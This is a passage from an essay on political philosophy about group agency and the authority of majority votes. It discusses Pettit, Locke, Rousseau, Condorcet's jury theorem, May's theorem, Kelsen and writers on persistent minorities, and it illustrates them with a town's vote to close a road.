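When a group overrules its members in order to stay consistent, its decisions become a poorer guide to what the members think. Pettit compares a party with a population that answers an opinion poll. The poll might find that most people want lower taxes, more defence spending and more of every other kind of spending. It would be unfair to call the population inconsistent, because each person's views may be consistent and the population never undertook to be consistent as a whole. The poll correctly reports the majority opinion on each question. A party whose members held the same mixture of opinions couldn't include all those majority views in its programme and also keep its word.

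Suppose the worker-owners' chair writes to the bank. She can truthfully say that the company has decided to give up the pay rise, but not that the workers want to give it up, because none of them does. A majority vote guarantees that most voters chose the result, whereas the company's decision has no such support. It may still represent the workers in the sense of authorisation, if they agreed to decide this way, and in the technical sense, since the procedure used everyone's votes, but it doesn't resemble their opinion on the pay rise at all.

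Workers may still want a company that keeps its commitments after its members have changed their minds, because a bank can then lend to it and expect the loan to be honoured. But an outsider who wants to know what the workers think about pay should ask the workers themselves.

### Objections from both sides

The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that people speak metaphorically when they say that a group believes or wants something. On his account, someone who says that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. The worker-owners' company is a counterexample, since it has decided on something that no worker favours.

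A critic can drop Quinton's analysis and still call the company's mind a useful fiction. "The company wants to give up the pay rise" is then short for saying that a rule the workers accept, applied to their votes, produced that result. Pettit answers that a well-organised group behaves in all the relevant ways like something with beliefs and aims, so the critic needs a reason to treat this as mere appearance. The critic can't just say that a mind must consist of mental stuff, because brain cells don't seem to be mental stuff either. The group also isn't controlled from outside, since its judgements come from its own procedures.

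This is a good reply to anyone who judges people and animals by what they do and how they are organised, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that a mind must have experiences. Studying more companies and courts is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because both sides can expect the same decisions from them.

Schumpeter argued that society has no brain or nerves with which to feel wants, and Pettit agrees that groups don't perceive, remember or feel. He calls them persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". If an interest is something that can make a life go better or worse for whoever is living it, then a group such as a company has no interests, because only people suffer when its plans fail. But it can still have plans, which is all Pettit's argument requires.

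The concession limits what anyone can infer from a group's aims. Even if the town is an agent, the shopkeeper has no reason to put up with the closure for its sake, only for the sake of the other residents. Pettit and List don't seem to want more than this. In *Group Agency* (2011), they recommend organising groups so that they protect their members' rights and interests and don't dominate them.

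Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, objects from the other direction. Carol Rovane also believes in group agents, but she argues that Pettit and List can't have them and still treat the members as whole, separate agents. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An agent has a point of view from which it weighs everything it thinks and decides what would be best, all things considered.
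2. The members of a group can create such a point of view by pooling what each of them considers relevant and weighing it together.
3. This thinking goes on in the members' heads, but it belongs to the group's point of view.
4. So part of what goes on in each member's head belongs to the group, and the point of view that remains to the member is smaller than a whole person's.

Rovane's main example is her own philosophy department at Columbia University, which had to decide what to require of its doctoral students. She wanted to require only a dissertation, while colleagues wanted various combinations of languages, logic, history and exams. Separate votes could have produced an incoherent list, and the director of graduate studies would have had to tell students that a majority voted for each item for different reasons. Instead, the department deliberated together, so Rovane helped weigh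 questions she would have set aside if she had been in charge, such as how well students should know a foreign language. She believes this thinking was literally the department's and not hers. In her view, no agent exists by nature, whether a group or a single human being. People have to make agents by deliberating, and an agent may be larger or smaller than one person.

Rovane also thinks that Pettit and List are wrong to start by trying to repair voting. People who vote the same way often have different reasons, so they will disagree on the next question. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, told the scientists there not to come to meetings with conclusions to defend. He wanted them to work out together what all their findings meant, and Rovane says it would have been outlandish for them to take a vote.

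Pettit had already given reasons in 2003 for thinking that human beings come first. People usually decide for themselves whether to join a group, leave it or act for it, and when someone does her part, others congratulate her and not a fragment of her. If her own wishes conflict with what the group requires, one person has to choose between them. This account seems to describe the department more naturally. A barrister can spend all day reasoning from a client's position that she privately rejects, and few people would conclude that she has become less than one agent. Rovane would reply that professors who deliberate as a department are making its decision, while someone who adopts another's viewpoint only imagines it. That difference is real, but it is better evidence that the decision belongs to the department than that the thinking doesn't belong to the professors.

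Her argument about responsibility is better. People who leave a group that is behaving badly may avoid complicity, but the group often carries on without them. One can accept this as a reason to hold the group itself responsible without accepting that its members are fragmented.

More recently, Olof Leffler argued in *Agent-Switching, Plight Inescapability, and Corporate Agency* that nobody can escape being an individual agent. He sees this as a problem for believers in group agents, who usually suppose that people can switch between acting as themselves and acting as part of a group. If he is right, the natural conclusion is that only the members act. This objection threatens Pettit's position less than Rovane's, because in Pettit's account members remain individuals who choose to act for the group.

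On Rovane's account, a group's decisions are an even less reliable guide to its members' views than they are on Pettit's. She says that a group's will, as she understands it, isn't in any sense a function of the members' individual views. If the department requires two languages, a student can't infer that most of the professors, or any of them, would individually have required two.

### Which groups qualify

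*Do group agents have free will?* (2023) observes that people commonly treat some organised groups, such as courts, corporations and states, as agents. The pedestrians on a street, or everyone with the same postcode, are at the other extreme. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) describes what separates the two kinds of group. A group agent needs an organisation that lets it pursue its goals flexibly as circumstances change. Its members must follow the guidance of a spokesperson they authorise or a collective voice they construct, for instance by voting. The group can then make commitments and keep them.

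An ordinary company meets these conditions, since its managers can sign a contract that still binds it after they have all retired. Its shareholders and staff don't need to vote on everything. Pettit allows members to be mostly passive, as long as they could leave or object and they all know they could.

The town is a harder case. A vote of 51 to 49 doesn't make 100 people into an agent, and if they voted on the road again every month, they would resemble the population in the poll. But suppose the town has a council that keeps minutes, tells the ambulance service which way to drive, and rejects a popular plan for a car park because it would conflict with the closure. Then Pettit's argument gives some reason to say that the town has a policy of its own. Almost all the evidence for this comes from what the council does over several years rather than from the vote.

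*What kinds of groups are group agents?* proposes a different test, under which a group is an agent if its own activities create and sustain it. A company that earns money and hires its own staff seems to pass. A jury probably fails because a court assembles and dismisses it, although Pettit counts juries among the groups that have a purpose. It isn't obvious which test is right about groups like juries.

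Humanity does badly on all of them. People trade and argue with one another, but they have no common procedure for reaching judgements and no record of past decisions that new ones must agree with. No spokesperson has authority from all of them, and nobody can resign from humanity, so staying in it doesn't show consent. Even a perfect poll of every living person would find only what the majority thinks about each question, and some of those majority views might well be incompatible. People could set up a body to decide for everyone, and in time it might become a group agent. But it would then face the same choice as the three judges, and to stay consistent it would sometimes have to overrule most people on Earth.

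## The view that a majority can decide for everyone

A defender of majority rule only has to claim that the shopkeeper, who voted to keep the road open, has some reason to treat the closure as her decision too. This doesn't require believing that the town is an agent. Some philosophers say she may have agreed to go along with the majority, or the vote may have shown her that she was wrong about what she wanted. Others point to merits of the rule itself, such as how much say it gives each voter and how few people it overrules. These arguments all work best when there are only two options, as there were for the road.

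### Locke on joining a body

John Locke argues in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who joins a community agrees to accept the majority's decisions. He starts with people who are free and equal, and says nobody may rule them without their consent. When they agree to form a community, they become one body. A body has to move one way, and it goes "whither the greater force carries it", which in a community means where the majority wants to go. If members could obey only the decisions they liked, their agreement would not have committed them to anything.

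Locke thought a community couldn't survive if it had to wait for everyone to agree. Illness and business would keep some people away from any meeting, and those who came would have different opinions and interests. He compared joining on those terms to Cato's going into the theatre only to walk out again. He allowed the founders to agree to require more than a majority, but if they formed a community without saying how it would decide, the majority would rule.

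The argument works well for a club. Suppose the shopkeeper joins a walking club that votes every month on where to go. She votes for the coast, but the club chooses the hills. She can say "we're going to the hills" without pretending she wanted to, and it would be odd for her to complain that nobody had asked her.

But the comparison with a moving body doesn't show that the larger number should win. Forty-nine determined people may be stronger than 51 who hardly care. A community could also move one way by drawing lots or obeying a king, and Locke himself says that a majority may hand its power to a few people or to one. He must also assume that consent is what moves a community and that each person's consent has equal weight. Following the majority doesn't always keep a group moving one way, either. For example, Pettit's political party would have voted for more spending of every kind and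 for no new taxes.

Most people never made the agreement Locke describes, just as they never made the one in Hobbes's theory. Locke accepts that parents can't make it for their children, so each person has to consent on growing up. Since few do so expressly, he also recognises tacit consent, which anyone gives by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or just travelling on its roads. This commits them to obeying its laws while they are there, but he says that only an express promise can make someone a member of the society. If the shopkeeper has never made such a promise, she has to respect the closure in the way that a visiting driver does, and Locke gives her no clear reason to think of it as the act of a body she belongs to.

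David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, argued that almost all governments had begun in conquest or usurpation, and that consent had hardly ever been the basis of one. Even in England's Revolution of 1688, he wrote, the majority of 700 people had settled the succession to the throne for nearly ten million. He also denied that people consent to a government by living under it, because most believe they owe it allegiance by birth and never suppose they have a choice. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. The shopkeeper could move to another town more easily than that, but she would lose her customers, so her staying is little evidence of what she thinks of majority votes.

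Hume called consent the best foundation of government where it exists, but he thought people have a duty to obey even without it, mainly because society would fall apart if they didn't. That gives the shopkeeper a reason to leave the barriers alone, but the same reason would apply if a prince had put them there.

### Rousseau on being mistaken

Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted to show that people can be free even when they have to obey laws they voted against. In *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he too begins with a contract that needs everyone's consent. People who refuse it are foreigners among the citizens, and once the state exists, living there counts as consent. After that, the majority's vote binds everyone.

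He answers that citizens share a general will, directed at their common interest, and that this is each citizen's own lasting will. When citizens vote on a law, each gives an opinion on whether it agrees with the general will. Counting the votes shows whether it does, so those who lose learn that they were mistaken about what they themselves willed. If they had won, they would have got the opposite of what they willed, and they would have been unfree only in that case.

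A person can get what she wants by losing a vote. Suppose some hikers all want to reach a hut before dark, and they vote on which way to go at a fork in the path. One of them votes to go right, but the majority votes to go left, which turns out to be the way to the hut.

The shopkeeper would be like the hiker if the residents had voted on whether the closure would be good for the town and that was what she cared about. But if she voted to protect her trade, losing the vote doesn't show that she was wrong to expect the closure to cost her money. In another chapter of the same book, *Whether the general will is fallible*, Rousseau distinguished the general will from the "will of all", which is the sum of people's private interests. He admitted that counting votes reveals the general will only if its qualities "still reside in the majority". Otherwise, he thought, nobody is free, whichever side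 they take.

Rousseau took long debates and quarrels as signs that private interests were winning, but he didn't trust every unanimous vote either. He recalled that under the emperor Otho, Roman senators cursed Otho's rival Vitellius while making a deafening noise, so that if Vitellius ever came to power, he wouldn't know what each of them had said.

A ballot doesn't record which question the voter was answering. If a parent votes for what is best for the town and a shopkeeper votes for what is best for her shop, the total combines answers to different questions, and it isn't clear what it is evidence for.

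Hans Kelsen, a jurist who helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution, objected to Rousseau's argument even when everyone votes on the common good, because he thought it had an authoritarian side (Lagerspetz 2017, *Kelsen on Democracy and Majority Decision*). If the vote shows what is best, the losers have to change their minds, and it becomes unreasonable for them to keep opposing the decision. Yet someone can sensibly accept that the road should close, given the vote, and still argue that closing it is a mistake, and democracies depend on people who do this.

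### Condorcet's jury theorem

How far the outvoted should change their minds depends on how reliable the majority is. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about this. Suppose 101 residents vote on whether closing the road would reduce accidents. One answer is right, and each resident has a probability of 0.55 of choosing it, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The probability of exactly k right answers is

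C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. Adding this up for every k from 51 to 101 gives 0.8438. The group is right about 84% of the time, though each member is right only 55% of the time. With three voters the figure would be about 0.575, and with 1,001 it would be above 0.999. Individual mistakes fall on both sides and mostly cancel out, while the slight tendency towards the right answer adds up.

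Grofman, Owen and Feld list the theorem's assumptions. The voters are equally competent and choose independently. They decide by simple majority between exactly two options, one of which is correct, and each option is equally likely to be correct before the vote. On these assumptions, for a given level of competence, the probability that a particular majority is right depends only on its lead in votes. After a vote of 51 to 49, the odds that the majority is right are (0.55/0.45)², or about 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.60. After a vote of 60 to 40, the probability is 0.98. The figure of 84% is an average over all possible results, and a two-vote lead is one of the weakest.

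So if the shopkeeper trusts the theorem and has no other evidence, she should think it about 60% likely that the closure will reduce accidents. That is a reason to be less sure of her own view, but it doesn't justify Rousseau's claim that the vote proves her mistaken. The theorem does support his advice to require something closer to unanimity on more serious questions and to accept a majority of one when a decision is urgent.

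The theorem also needs a fact for people to be right or wrong about. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the theorem's main metaphysical assumption in *Jury Theorems*. There is a fact about whether accidents will fall, but there may be no fact about whether a safer street is worth the shopkeeper's lost trade. Residents could agree on every forecast and still vote differently.

Competence matters just as much. If each of 101 voters had a 45% chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 16% of the time, and a larger group would do worse. Residents could be this unreliable if most of them shared a misconception about traffic.

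Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. If 51 of the 101 residents copied the same neighbour, the majority would always agree with him or her and be right only as often as that neighbour was. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and competence are in tension. A published traffic count, for example, makes everyone better informed, but a mistake in it misleads everyone at once. They think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible depends on premises that nobody has justified.

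### An equal say

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority rule without assuming that the majority is likely to be right. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics, in which people need a common policy but disagree about what it should be. They may still disagree after an honest discussion, and they can't settle the matter by choosing the right answer, because they disagree about what it is. Waldron argues that majority voting respects them because it doesn't require anyone to hide or give up an opinion for the sake of consensus, and it gives each person's view as much weight as it can have while everyone's view counts equally.

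The shopkeeper can accept this without agreeing that she was mistaken. She can think the closure was foolish and still recognise that the town gave her judgement the same weight as the parent's.

Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) explains why this might give her a duty to comply. People understand their own lives better than other people's, and they tend to favour their own interests even when they try to be fair. Each resident therefore has reason to worry about living under someone else's idea of fairness. Christiano thinks people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals, and an equal vote lets them see it. If the shopkeeper moved the barriers at night, she would be putting her own judgement above everyone else's. This argument doesn't depend on her having promised anything. It also limits what a majority can decide, because taking away her vote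 would destroy the equality that gives the majority's decisions their authority.

A theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May makes the idea of an equal say more exact. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered votes between two options in which people may abstain. He proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

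- *Decisiveness*: every combination of votes leads to a result, which may be a tie.
- *Anonymity*, as in List and Pettit's theorem: who cast which vote makes no difference.
- *Neutrality*: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if the result is a tie or a win for one option, and one voter then moves towards that option while nobody else changes, that option wins.

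Majority rule meets all four. To see why no other rule does, take an example with seven voters, like the one in the lecture slides *May's Theorem*. Three vote to close the road, three vote to keep it open and one abstains. Suppose some rule closes the road. If all six voters then switch sides, neutrality requires the rule to keep the road open. But there are still three votes on each side and one abstention, so anonymity requires the same result as before. The rule can't do both. The same contradiction follows if the rule first keeps the road open, so equal votes must produce a tie.

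If the person who abstained now votes for closure, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win for closure. Further vote changes toward closure can produce any larger lead, and closure still wins after each change. The side with more votes therefore always wins, which is majority rule.

Other familiar rules each break one of the conditions. Requiring two-thirds of the votes to close the road favours keeping it open, which breaks neutrality. Giving the mayor two votes breaks anonymity. Declaring a tie whenever the lead is under ten votes breaks positive responsiveness.

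May's theorem doesn't show that a town should accept its conditions. Neutrality is doubtful when one of the options is hard to undo. The residents can reopen a road next year, but they can't put back the old oak beside it, so they might reasonably require more than a bare majority to cut it down. Anonymity prevents the town from giving more weight to people with more at stake. The theorem also assumes that the list of voters is already settled. People from the next village may use the road every day, but they have no say if only residents can vote.

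Equality may not single out majority rule either. A coin toss treats all 100 residents alike, but Waldron can reply that their opinions deserve some weight. The town could instead draw one ballot at random and follow it. Each resident would then have a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the matter, and closure would have a 51% chance of winning. May's theorem doesn't cover this method, because it deals only with rules under which the votes alone determine the result. A defender of majority rule needs some other reason to prefer it to drawing a ballot.

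### Kelsen on living under one's own rules

One reason is that drawing from the hat would often overrule more people than it satisfied. Kelsen's defence of majority rule starts from a similar comparison. According to *The Making of Kelsen's Concept of Democracy* (2026), he based majority rule more on equal freedom than on equality. He reasoned that if not everyone can live only under rules they have agreed to, at least the majority should.

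Kelsen considered a person politically free to the extent that the rules over her match her own will. Everyone would be completely free only if they all agreed to every rule and continued to agree to it. Since people disagree, he looked for the rule that limits the number who have to live with a decision against their will. Suppose the town has 101 voters, which avoids ties, and an existing arrangement stays in place unless enough of them vote to change it. The most people it can overrule are then:

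| Votes needed for a change | Most people on the losing side |
|---|---|
| 30 | 71 |
| 51 (simple majority) | 50 |
| 76 | 75 |
| 101 (unanimity) | 100 |

In a group of 101 people, only simple majority rule keeps the losing side below half. If 30 votes were enough to make a change, 30 people could impose it on the other 71, and if it took 76 votes, the change could fail even though 75 people wanted it.

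Kelsen thought that requiring unanimity protects freedom better than majority rule only when people are founding a society. Unanimity means that nobody has to accept a change they oppose, but most people don't take part in founding their society. Chwaszcza (2017), in *Kelsen on Democracy in Light of Contemporary Theories of Human Rights*, quotes Kelsen as saying that a person "is usually born into an already established social order". From then on, the only practical question is whether to change the existing rules, and requiring unanimity would let one contented resident keep 100 others under a rule they had never chosen.

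Kelsen also argued from relativism that if no opinion about the common good is objectively better than any other, a decision should treat them all equally, as majority rule does. Lagerspetz points out that "all opinions should be treated equally" is itself an opinion about what ought to happen, so a relativist can't regard it as better than its opposite. The argument from freedom doesn't have this problem.

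If freedom only means that the rules match what a person wants, slaves can become free by learning to want nothing that their master forbids. People whose master orders only what they would have done anyway are free too. As Lagerspetz notes, Kelsen sometimes adds that a free person must have taken part in making the rules. With that addition, the parent is free with respect to the road closure, but she wouldn't be if a prince had closed the road to please her.

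The shopkeeper also took part, but the closure doesn't match her will, so by Kelsen's definition it limits her freedom. Rousseau would have tried to persuade her that she secretly wanted it. Kelsen could say only that any other rule might have overruled more people. That is a reason for the town to adopt majority rule, but it may not make her feel that this particular result is hers.

He did give the shopkeeper a right to keep fighting the decision. In his view, a decision remains legitimate only as long as a majority supports it. People can't know whether a majority still does unless opponents are free to argue against it, call another vote and win. So a majority that silenced her would undermine its own claim to rule. Chwaszcza objects that rights justified in this way serve to keep democracy working, whereas human rights are supposed to protect individuals for their own sake.

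### The Rae–Taylor theorem

Kelsen's figures describe the worst case for each rule. The political scientist Douglas Rae asked instead how often a voter could expect to get her way, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that she can expect to get it most often under simple majority rule. In the proof, the voter must choose a rule before she knows what questions will come up or what she will think about them. She treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely and every decision as equally important.

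If five people each vote yes or no at random and the majority decides, any one of them is on the winning side when at least two of the other four vote as she does. The other four can vote in 16 equally likely ways. At least two of them agree with her in 11 of these (exactly two in six cases, exactly three in four cases, and all four in one case), so she is on the winning side with probability 11/16, or about 69%.

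Now suppose that a change needs all five votes. If she votes no, which happens half the time, she always gets her way. If she votes yes, she gets it only when the other four also vote yes, which has a probability of 1/16. Her chance of agreeing with the outcome is

½ × 1 + ½ × 1/16 = 17/32,

or about 53%. Lagerspetz also works out the case in which a change needs four votes out of five, and gets 20/32.

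When people choose between two options, majority rule satisfies the larger group. No other rule can satisfy more people in any single vote, so none can satisfy more on average. Since the five voters are all in the same position, each can expect to be satisfied equally often.

The theorem gives the shopkeeper a reason to have chosen majority rule in advance, though in a large group it may not be a strong one. If every decision were made by tossing a coin, she would still agree with half of them. With 101 people voting at random, majority rule raises that only to about 54%. In practice opinions cluster, so the winning side is often much larger than it would be by chance. But clustering also makes some combinations of votes more likely than others, while the theorem assumes they are all equally likely.

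Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, compared voting rules for people who do not yet know which option they will prefer or how strongly. Among rules that treat voters alike and give nobody a reason to vote insincerely, majority rule was in many cases the best for everyone, judged before they knew their preferences. In some cases where people's preferences were correlated, however, another such rule was better for everyone.

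All these calculations apply to people who don't yet know which side they will be on. The shopkeeper might reasonably have accepted majority rule before she knew what the town would vote on, and she can put up with losing over the road if she expects to win other votes. But if the same 51 people will also outvote her on parking, market days and the library, she can learn very little about her own chances from the average.

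## The view that a majority speaks only for itself

Majority rule may well be the best rule for people who don't yet know which side they will be on, but the 49 residents who wanted the road open do know. Many writers have argued on behalf of people like them. On these writers' view, the 51 spoke only for themselves, and calling the result the town's decision, or the shopkeeper's, mostly pressures her to stop complaining.

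### Voting as consent

In *On Voting*, a passage from his pamphlet *No Treason* No. VI (1870), the American lawyer and abolitionist Lysander Spooner denied that people who vote, as the shopkeeper did, thereby agree to go by the result. He argued that a vote could bind at most the people who cast it, and he guessed that in the first decades of the United States Constitution the law had let no more than a tenth of the population vote. He didn't think it bound even the voters, because a man who never consented to a government may find that it taxes him anyway and that other people use the ballot to control him, so he votes to protect himself. Spooner compared him to a man forced into battle, who must kill or be killed and whose shots don't prove that he chose to fight.

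The shopkeeper's ballot fits this description. If she had stayed at home, her side would have lost 51 to 48, and the barriers would still have gone up. Her vote is good evidence that she wanted the road open, but hardly any evidence that she wanted a vote to settle the matter.

The argument depends on the outvoted parent being unable to opt out. In a walking club, which people can easily leave, voting comes closer to a promise. The argument also proves more than the outvoted need, because by the same reasoning the parent who voted with the majority didn't consent to majority rule either. And it doesn't affect Christiano's defence of majority rule, which is based on equality rather than consent.

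The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had once been quite confident that he could find a justification for democracy, but in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) he rejected the authority of majorities, meaning their right to command and to be obeyed. For Wolff, an autonomous person decides for herself what she ought to do. She may do what someone tells her because she has judged it right, but never just because that person said so. If everyone voted on every law, and a law needed every vote, nobody would have to obey a law she hadn't chosen. Under majority rule, the minority has to obey laws it didn't choose. Wolff accepted that people who had promised to go along with the majority would be obliged to do so, but he thought they would have given up their autonomy, as they would by promising to obey a king.

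This standard is very demanding. Someone who has promised to meet a friend at six no longer decides at half past five whether to go, and few people would say that she has lost anything important. A promise to abide by a vote may be more like that than like a promise to obey a king, especially if the person who made it can campaign to reverse the result. Still, defenders of majority rule have to accept Wolff's point that if the shopkeeper ought to respect the closure, the reason can't be that she willed it.

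### A count in place of a fight

People haven't always expected an outvoted minority to give way. In *The Sociology of Georg Simmel*, the German sociologist wrote that medieval English noblemen who had opposed a tax, or missed the meeting about it, often refused to pay. He described two very different reasons why a minority might give way.

One reason for a minority to accept a vote is that the majority is stronger. The voters count as equals, so the larger side would probably win a fight, and counting heads shows this without one. Simmel compared voting to the negotiations by which hostile parties avoid a war. On this account, the 49 learn from a vote of 51 to 49 that resistance would be hopeless, and nobody has to pretend that the 49 wanted the result.

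The other reason is that people suppose the group has a single will, which exists whatever its members think and which the majority knows better than the minority does. On this view, the 49 give way to the town, to which they also belong, and not to the 51. Simmel read Locke and Rousseau as theorists of this kind. In an earlier essay, *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology*, he called the move from one idea to the other an enormously important step. Among the old Germanic peoples, he wrote, a community's will existed only in its members, so the community had no will and couldn't act while any member dissented. In the later Middle Ages, people often held that the minority, once outvoted, ought to adopt the majority's will as right.

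The idea of a single will dealt with a practical difficulty, since a group has to do one thing while its members want several. But Simmel called the belief that the majority expresses the will of the whole "an entirely undemonstrable dogma". In his example, second-century Christian assemblies passed resolutions that did not bind those who disagreed, but later councils settled articles of faith by majority vote and declared dissenters to be non-Christians. He thought this made sense only if God was always with the majority.

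He did think majority voting suited some questions better than others. In 1266 the law of Leiden required all eight city jurors to agree before the city admitted an outsider, but only a majority to decide a court case. In court, the jurors only had to see how existing law applied. Admitting a newcomer affected the citizens' interests in conflicting ways, so the jurors had no common standard to apply. The road vote combined both kinds of question, since it involved a factual question about accidents and a conflict of interests.

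Simmel also saw that losing a vote differs from losing a fight. A defeated army can go home, but the shopkeeper belongs to the town, so she has to help carry out the decision she opposed, for example by paying taxes that fund the barriers. Because the decision shows no trace of her dissent, Simmel thought she was responsible for it as well. Delivery drivers who blame the town for closing the road are therefore also blaming her.

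### Wollheim's paradox

If she also believes in democracy, she seems to contradict herself. In *A Paradox in the Theory of Democracy* (1962), the philosopher Richard Wollheim imagined a machine that takes in citizens' choices and produces a single choice according to a rule. Before the count, the shopkeeper thinks the town ought to keep the road open. After it, she thinks the town ought to close the road, because she believes in majority rule. But she hasn't changed her mind about traffic or trade, so she still thinks the road ought to stay open, and the town can't do both.

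If everyone's vote were conditional, meaning only "keep it open if most people agree", the ballots would contain no opinions to count. So it doesn't help to interpret her vote that way.

Wollheim's own solution was that her two judgements rest on different kinds of principle. One concerns the merits of closing the road, and the other concerns whatever option a certain procedure selects, which this time happened to be closure. Most later writers have given some version of this reply, and it seems right. A tennis player may be sure that her shot landed in and also think, once the umpire has called it out, that her opponent should get the point, because where the ball landed and what to do after the call are separate questions.

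This means the shopkeeper isn't contradicting herself. But her second judgement is about what the town should do given the vote. She can cooperate with the majority without it being able to speak for her, and anyone who quotes that judgement as her view of the road misreports her.

### Majority tyranny

James Madison, one of the main framers of the United States Constitution, worried more about what majorities would do with their power. In *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), he defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who act together from a passion or interest opposed to other people's rights or to the interests of the whole community. He considered a majority faction more dangerous because voting gives it power, whereas the rest can vote down a minority faction. Madison compared legislation to a lawsuit. No one may be a judge in his own cause, yet legislators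 who decide between creditors and debtors are themselves creditors and debtors. His remedy was a large republic with so many different interests that a majority would seldom share a motive for oppressing the others.

John Stuart Mill complained in *On Liberty* (1859) about the phrase "the will of the people". He wrote that the people who exercise power aren't always the people they exercise it over, and that so-called self-government is the government of each person by all the rest. In practice, he said, the will of the people means the will of the most numerous or the most active part of them. Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, he added that it may not even be the will of the most numerous part. If each of 100 equal districts elects a member with 51% of its votes, and 51 of those members pass a law, they may owe their seats to only 26% of the voters.

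Neither of them thought every majority decision is tyrannical, and closing a road to cars would be a strange example of tyranny. If the shopkeeper has a complaint about this vote in particular, it is probably about how much she stood to lose.

### Fifty-one who barely care

The political scientist Robert Dahl took up this complaint in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), asking what should happen when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. Suppose that closing the road benefits each of the 51 by one point and harms each of the 49 by ten. The closure then brings 51 points of benefit and 490 points of harm, but it still passes under majority rule because each vote counts equally.

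Any such points are invented, and economists have long disputed whether anyone can compare one person's points with another's. How many evenings people will give up to a campaign, for example, is a rough sign of intensity, but those who learn that strong feelings count have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Dahl doubted that any constitutional rule could reliably pick out the minorities that care most. Equal representation of the states in the United States Senate, for instance, gives extra weight to people in small states whether they feel strongly or not. Some newer schemes require voters to give something up to express a strong preference. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2017) studies one such scheme, in which voters can save votes for the decisions they care about most.

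How strongly voters feel matters less if the losers keep changing. The shopkeeper may lose the vote on the road, which she cares about a great deal, but win the vote on the library as part of a lukewarm majority, while someone who cares more loses. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that people speak of "the majority" and "the minority" as if each were one identifiable group. This may be justified when race, religion or class defines the groups, but otherwise each question can have its own majority.

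### Persistent minorities

The legal scholar Lani Guinier studied places where the same people keep losing votes. In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), she described a Chicago high school where final-year students voted on the music for their dance. White students far outnumbered black students and got their choices every time, so the black students held their own dance. Each ballot had counted equally, but Guinier objected that a majority that never has to fear becoming the minority has no reason to take the others into account.

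Suppose three of five voters form a fixed majority that always votes together, each way equally often. This bloc decides every vote. The other two each agree with the outcome half the time if they vote independently of the bloc, and never if they always oppose it.

| | Each bloc member agrees | Each of the other two agrees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc, all five vote independently | – | – | 69% |
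| Bloc of three, other two independent | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Bloc of three, other two always opposed | 100% | 0% | 60% |

When three of the five members vote as a bloc and the other two vote independently, the average rate at which members agree with the outcome rises from 69% to 80%, although the other two have lost all influence. Those two would agree with the outcome just as often if they didn't vote. If they always oppose the bloc, they would agree with the outcome more often if the group tossed a coin instead of voting. The Rae–Taylor theorem excludes these cases by assuming that every combination of votes is equally likely.

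Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality*, treats persistent minorities as a limit on democracy's authority and distinguishes their problem from tyranny. The majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well, but it follows its own idea of good treatment. A group that loses nearly every vote lives under someone else's idea of fairness all the time, which an equal vote was meant to guard against, and it can't easily see its society as treating it as an equal.

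Arash Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that members of such a group also have less power, even though their votes have the same weight. He points to the "power of numbers", which a person has when many others are disposed to act as she does, whether or not she controls them. Majority rule meets formal conditions of equality like May's, but Abizadeh concludes that in real conditions equality sometimes calls for formally unequal institutions, such as federalism.

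Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, accept that persistent minorities have a complaint but doubt that it concerns each member's power. They imagine 2,000,001 white voters who always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters who always vote against it. To measure one white voter's power, they ask what would happen if he alone voted differently. White supremacy would pass anyway, as it would if one black voter switched. The white voters always vote alike, but that doesn't mean the rest would have followed him if he had switched. Similarly, two newspapers may report all the same scandals, but if one had kept quiet about a scandal, the other would still have printed it.

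They also construct a case in which someone who usually loses has more power than someone who usually wins. Voter 1 favours a measure, and voters 4 and 5 oppose it. Voters 2 and 3 always vote together. Say they join voter 1 in 40% of such votes and voters 4 and 5 in the other 60%, so voter 1 loses most of the time. Ingham and Kolodny borrow Abizadeh's own way of scoring a vote. It earns 1 if it is one of three on the winning side, 3/4 if it is one of four, 3/5 if it is one of five, and nothing if it loses. The average scores are:

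| | If they vote for the measure | If they vote against it |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Voter 5 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Whichever way the two of them vote, voter 1's vote has more effect on the result than voter 5's. She decides the result when the others split two against two, and voter 5's vote is never needed as much. This may not comfort her much, because she gets her score of 0.76 by voting against what she wants. If both vote as they wish, she scores 0.40 and he scores 0.45. But she would score higher than him even when both vote as they wish if voters 2 and 3 sided with her slightly more often, in 45% of votes.

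The example seriously weakens the claim that members of a persistent minority always have less power as individuals. The black voters still have other complaints: white supremacy oppresses them, they never get what they vote for, and as a group they can never decide anything. Abizadeh has continued to defend his side, and *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025) argues that a person can play a causal role in an outcome without making a difference to it.

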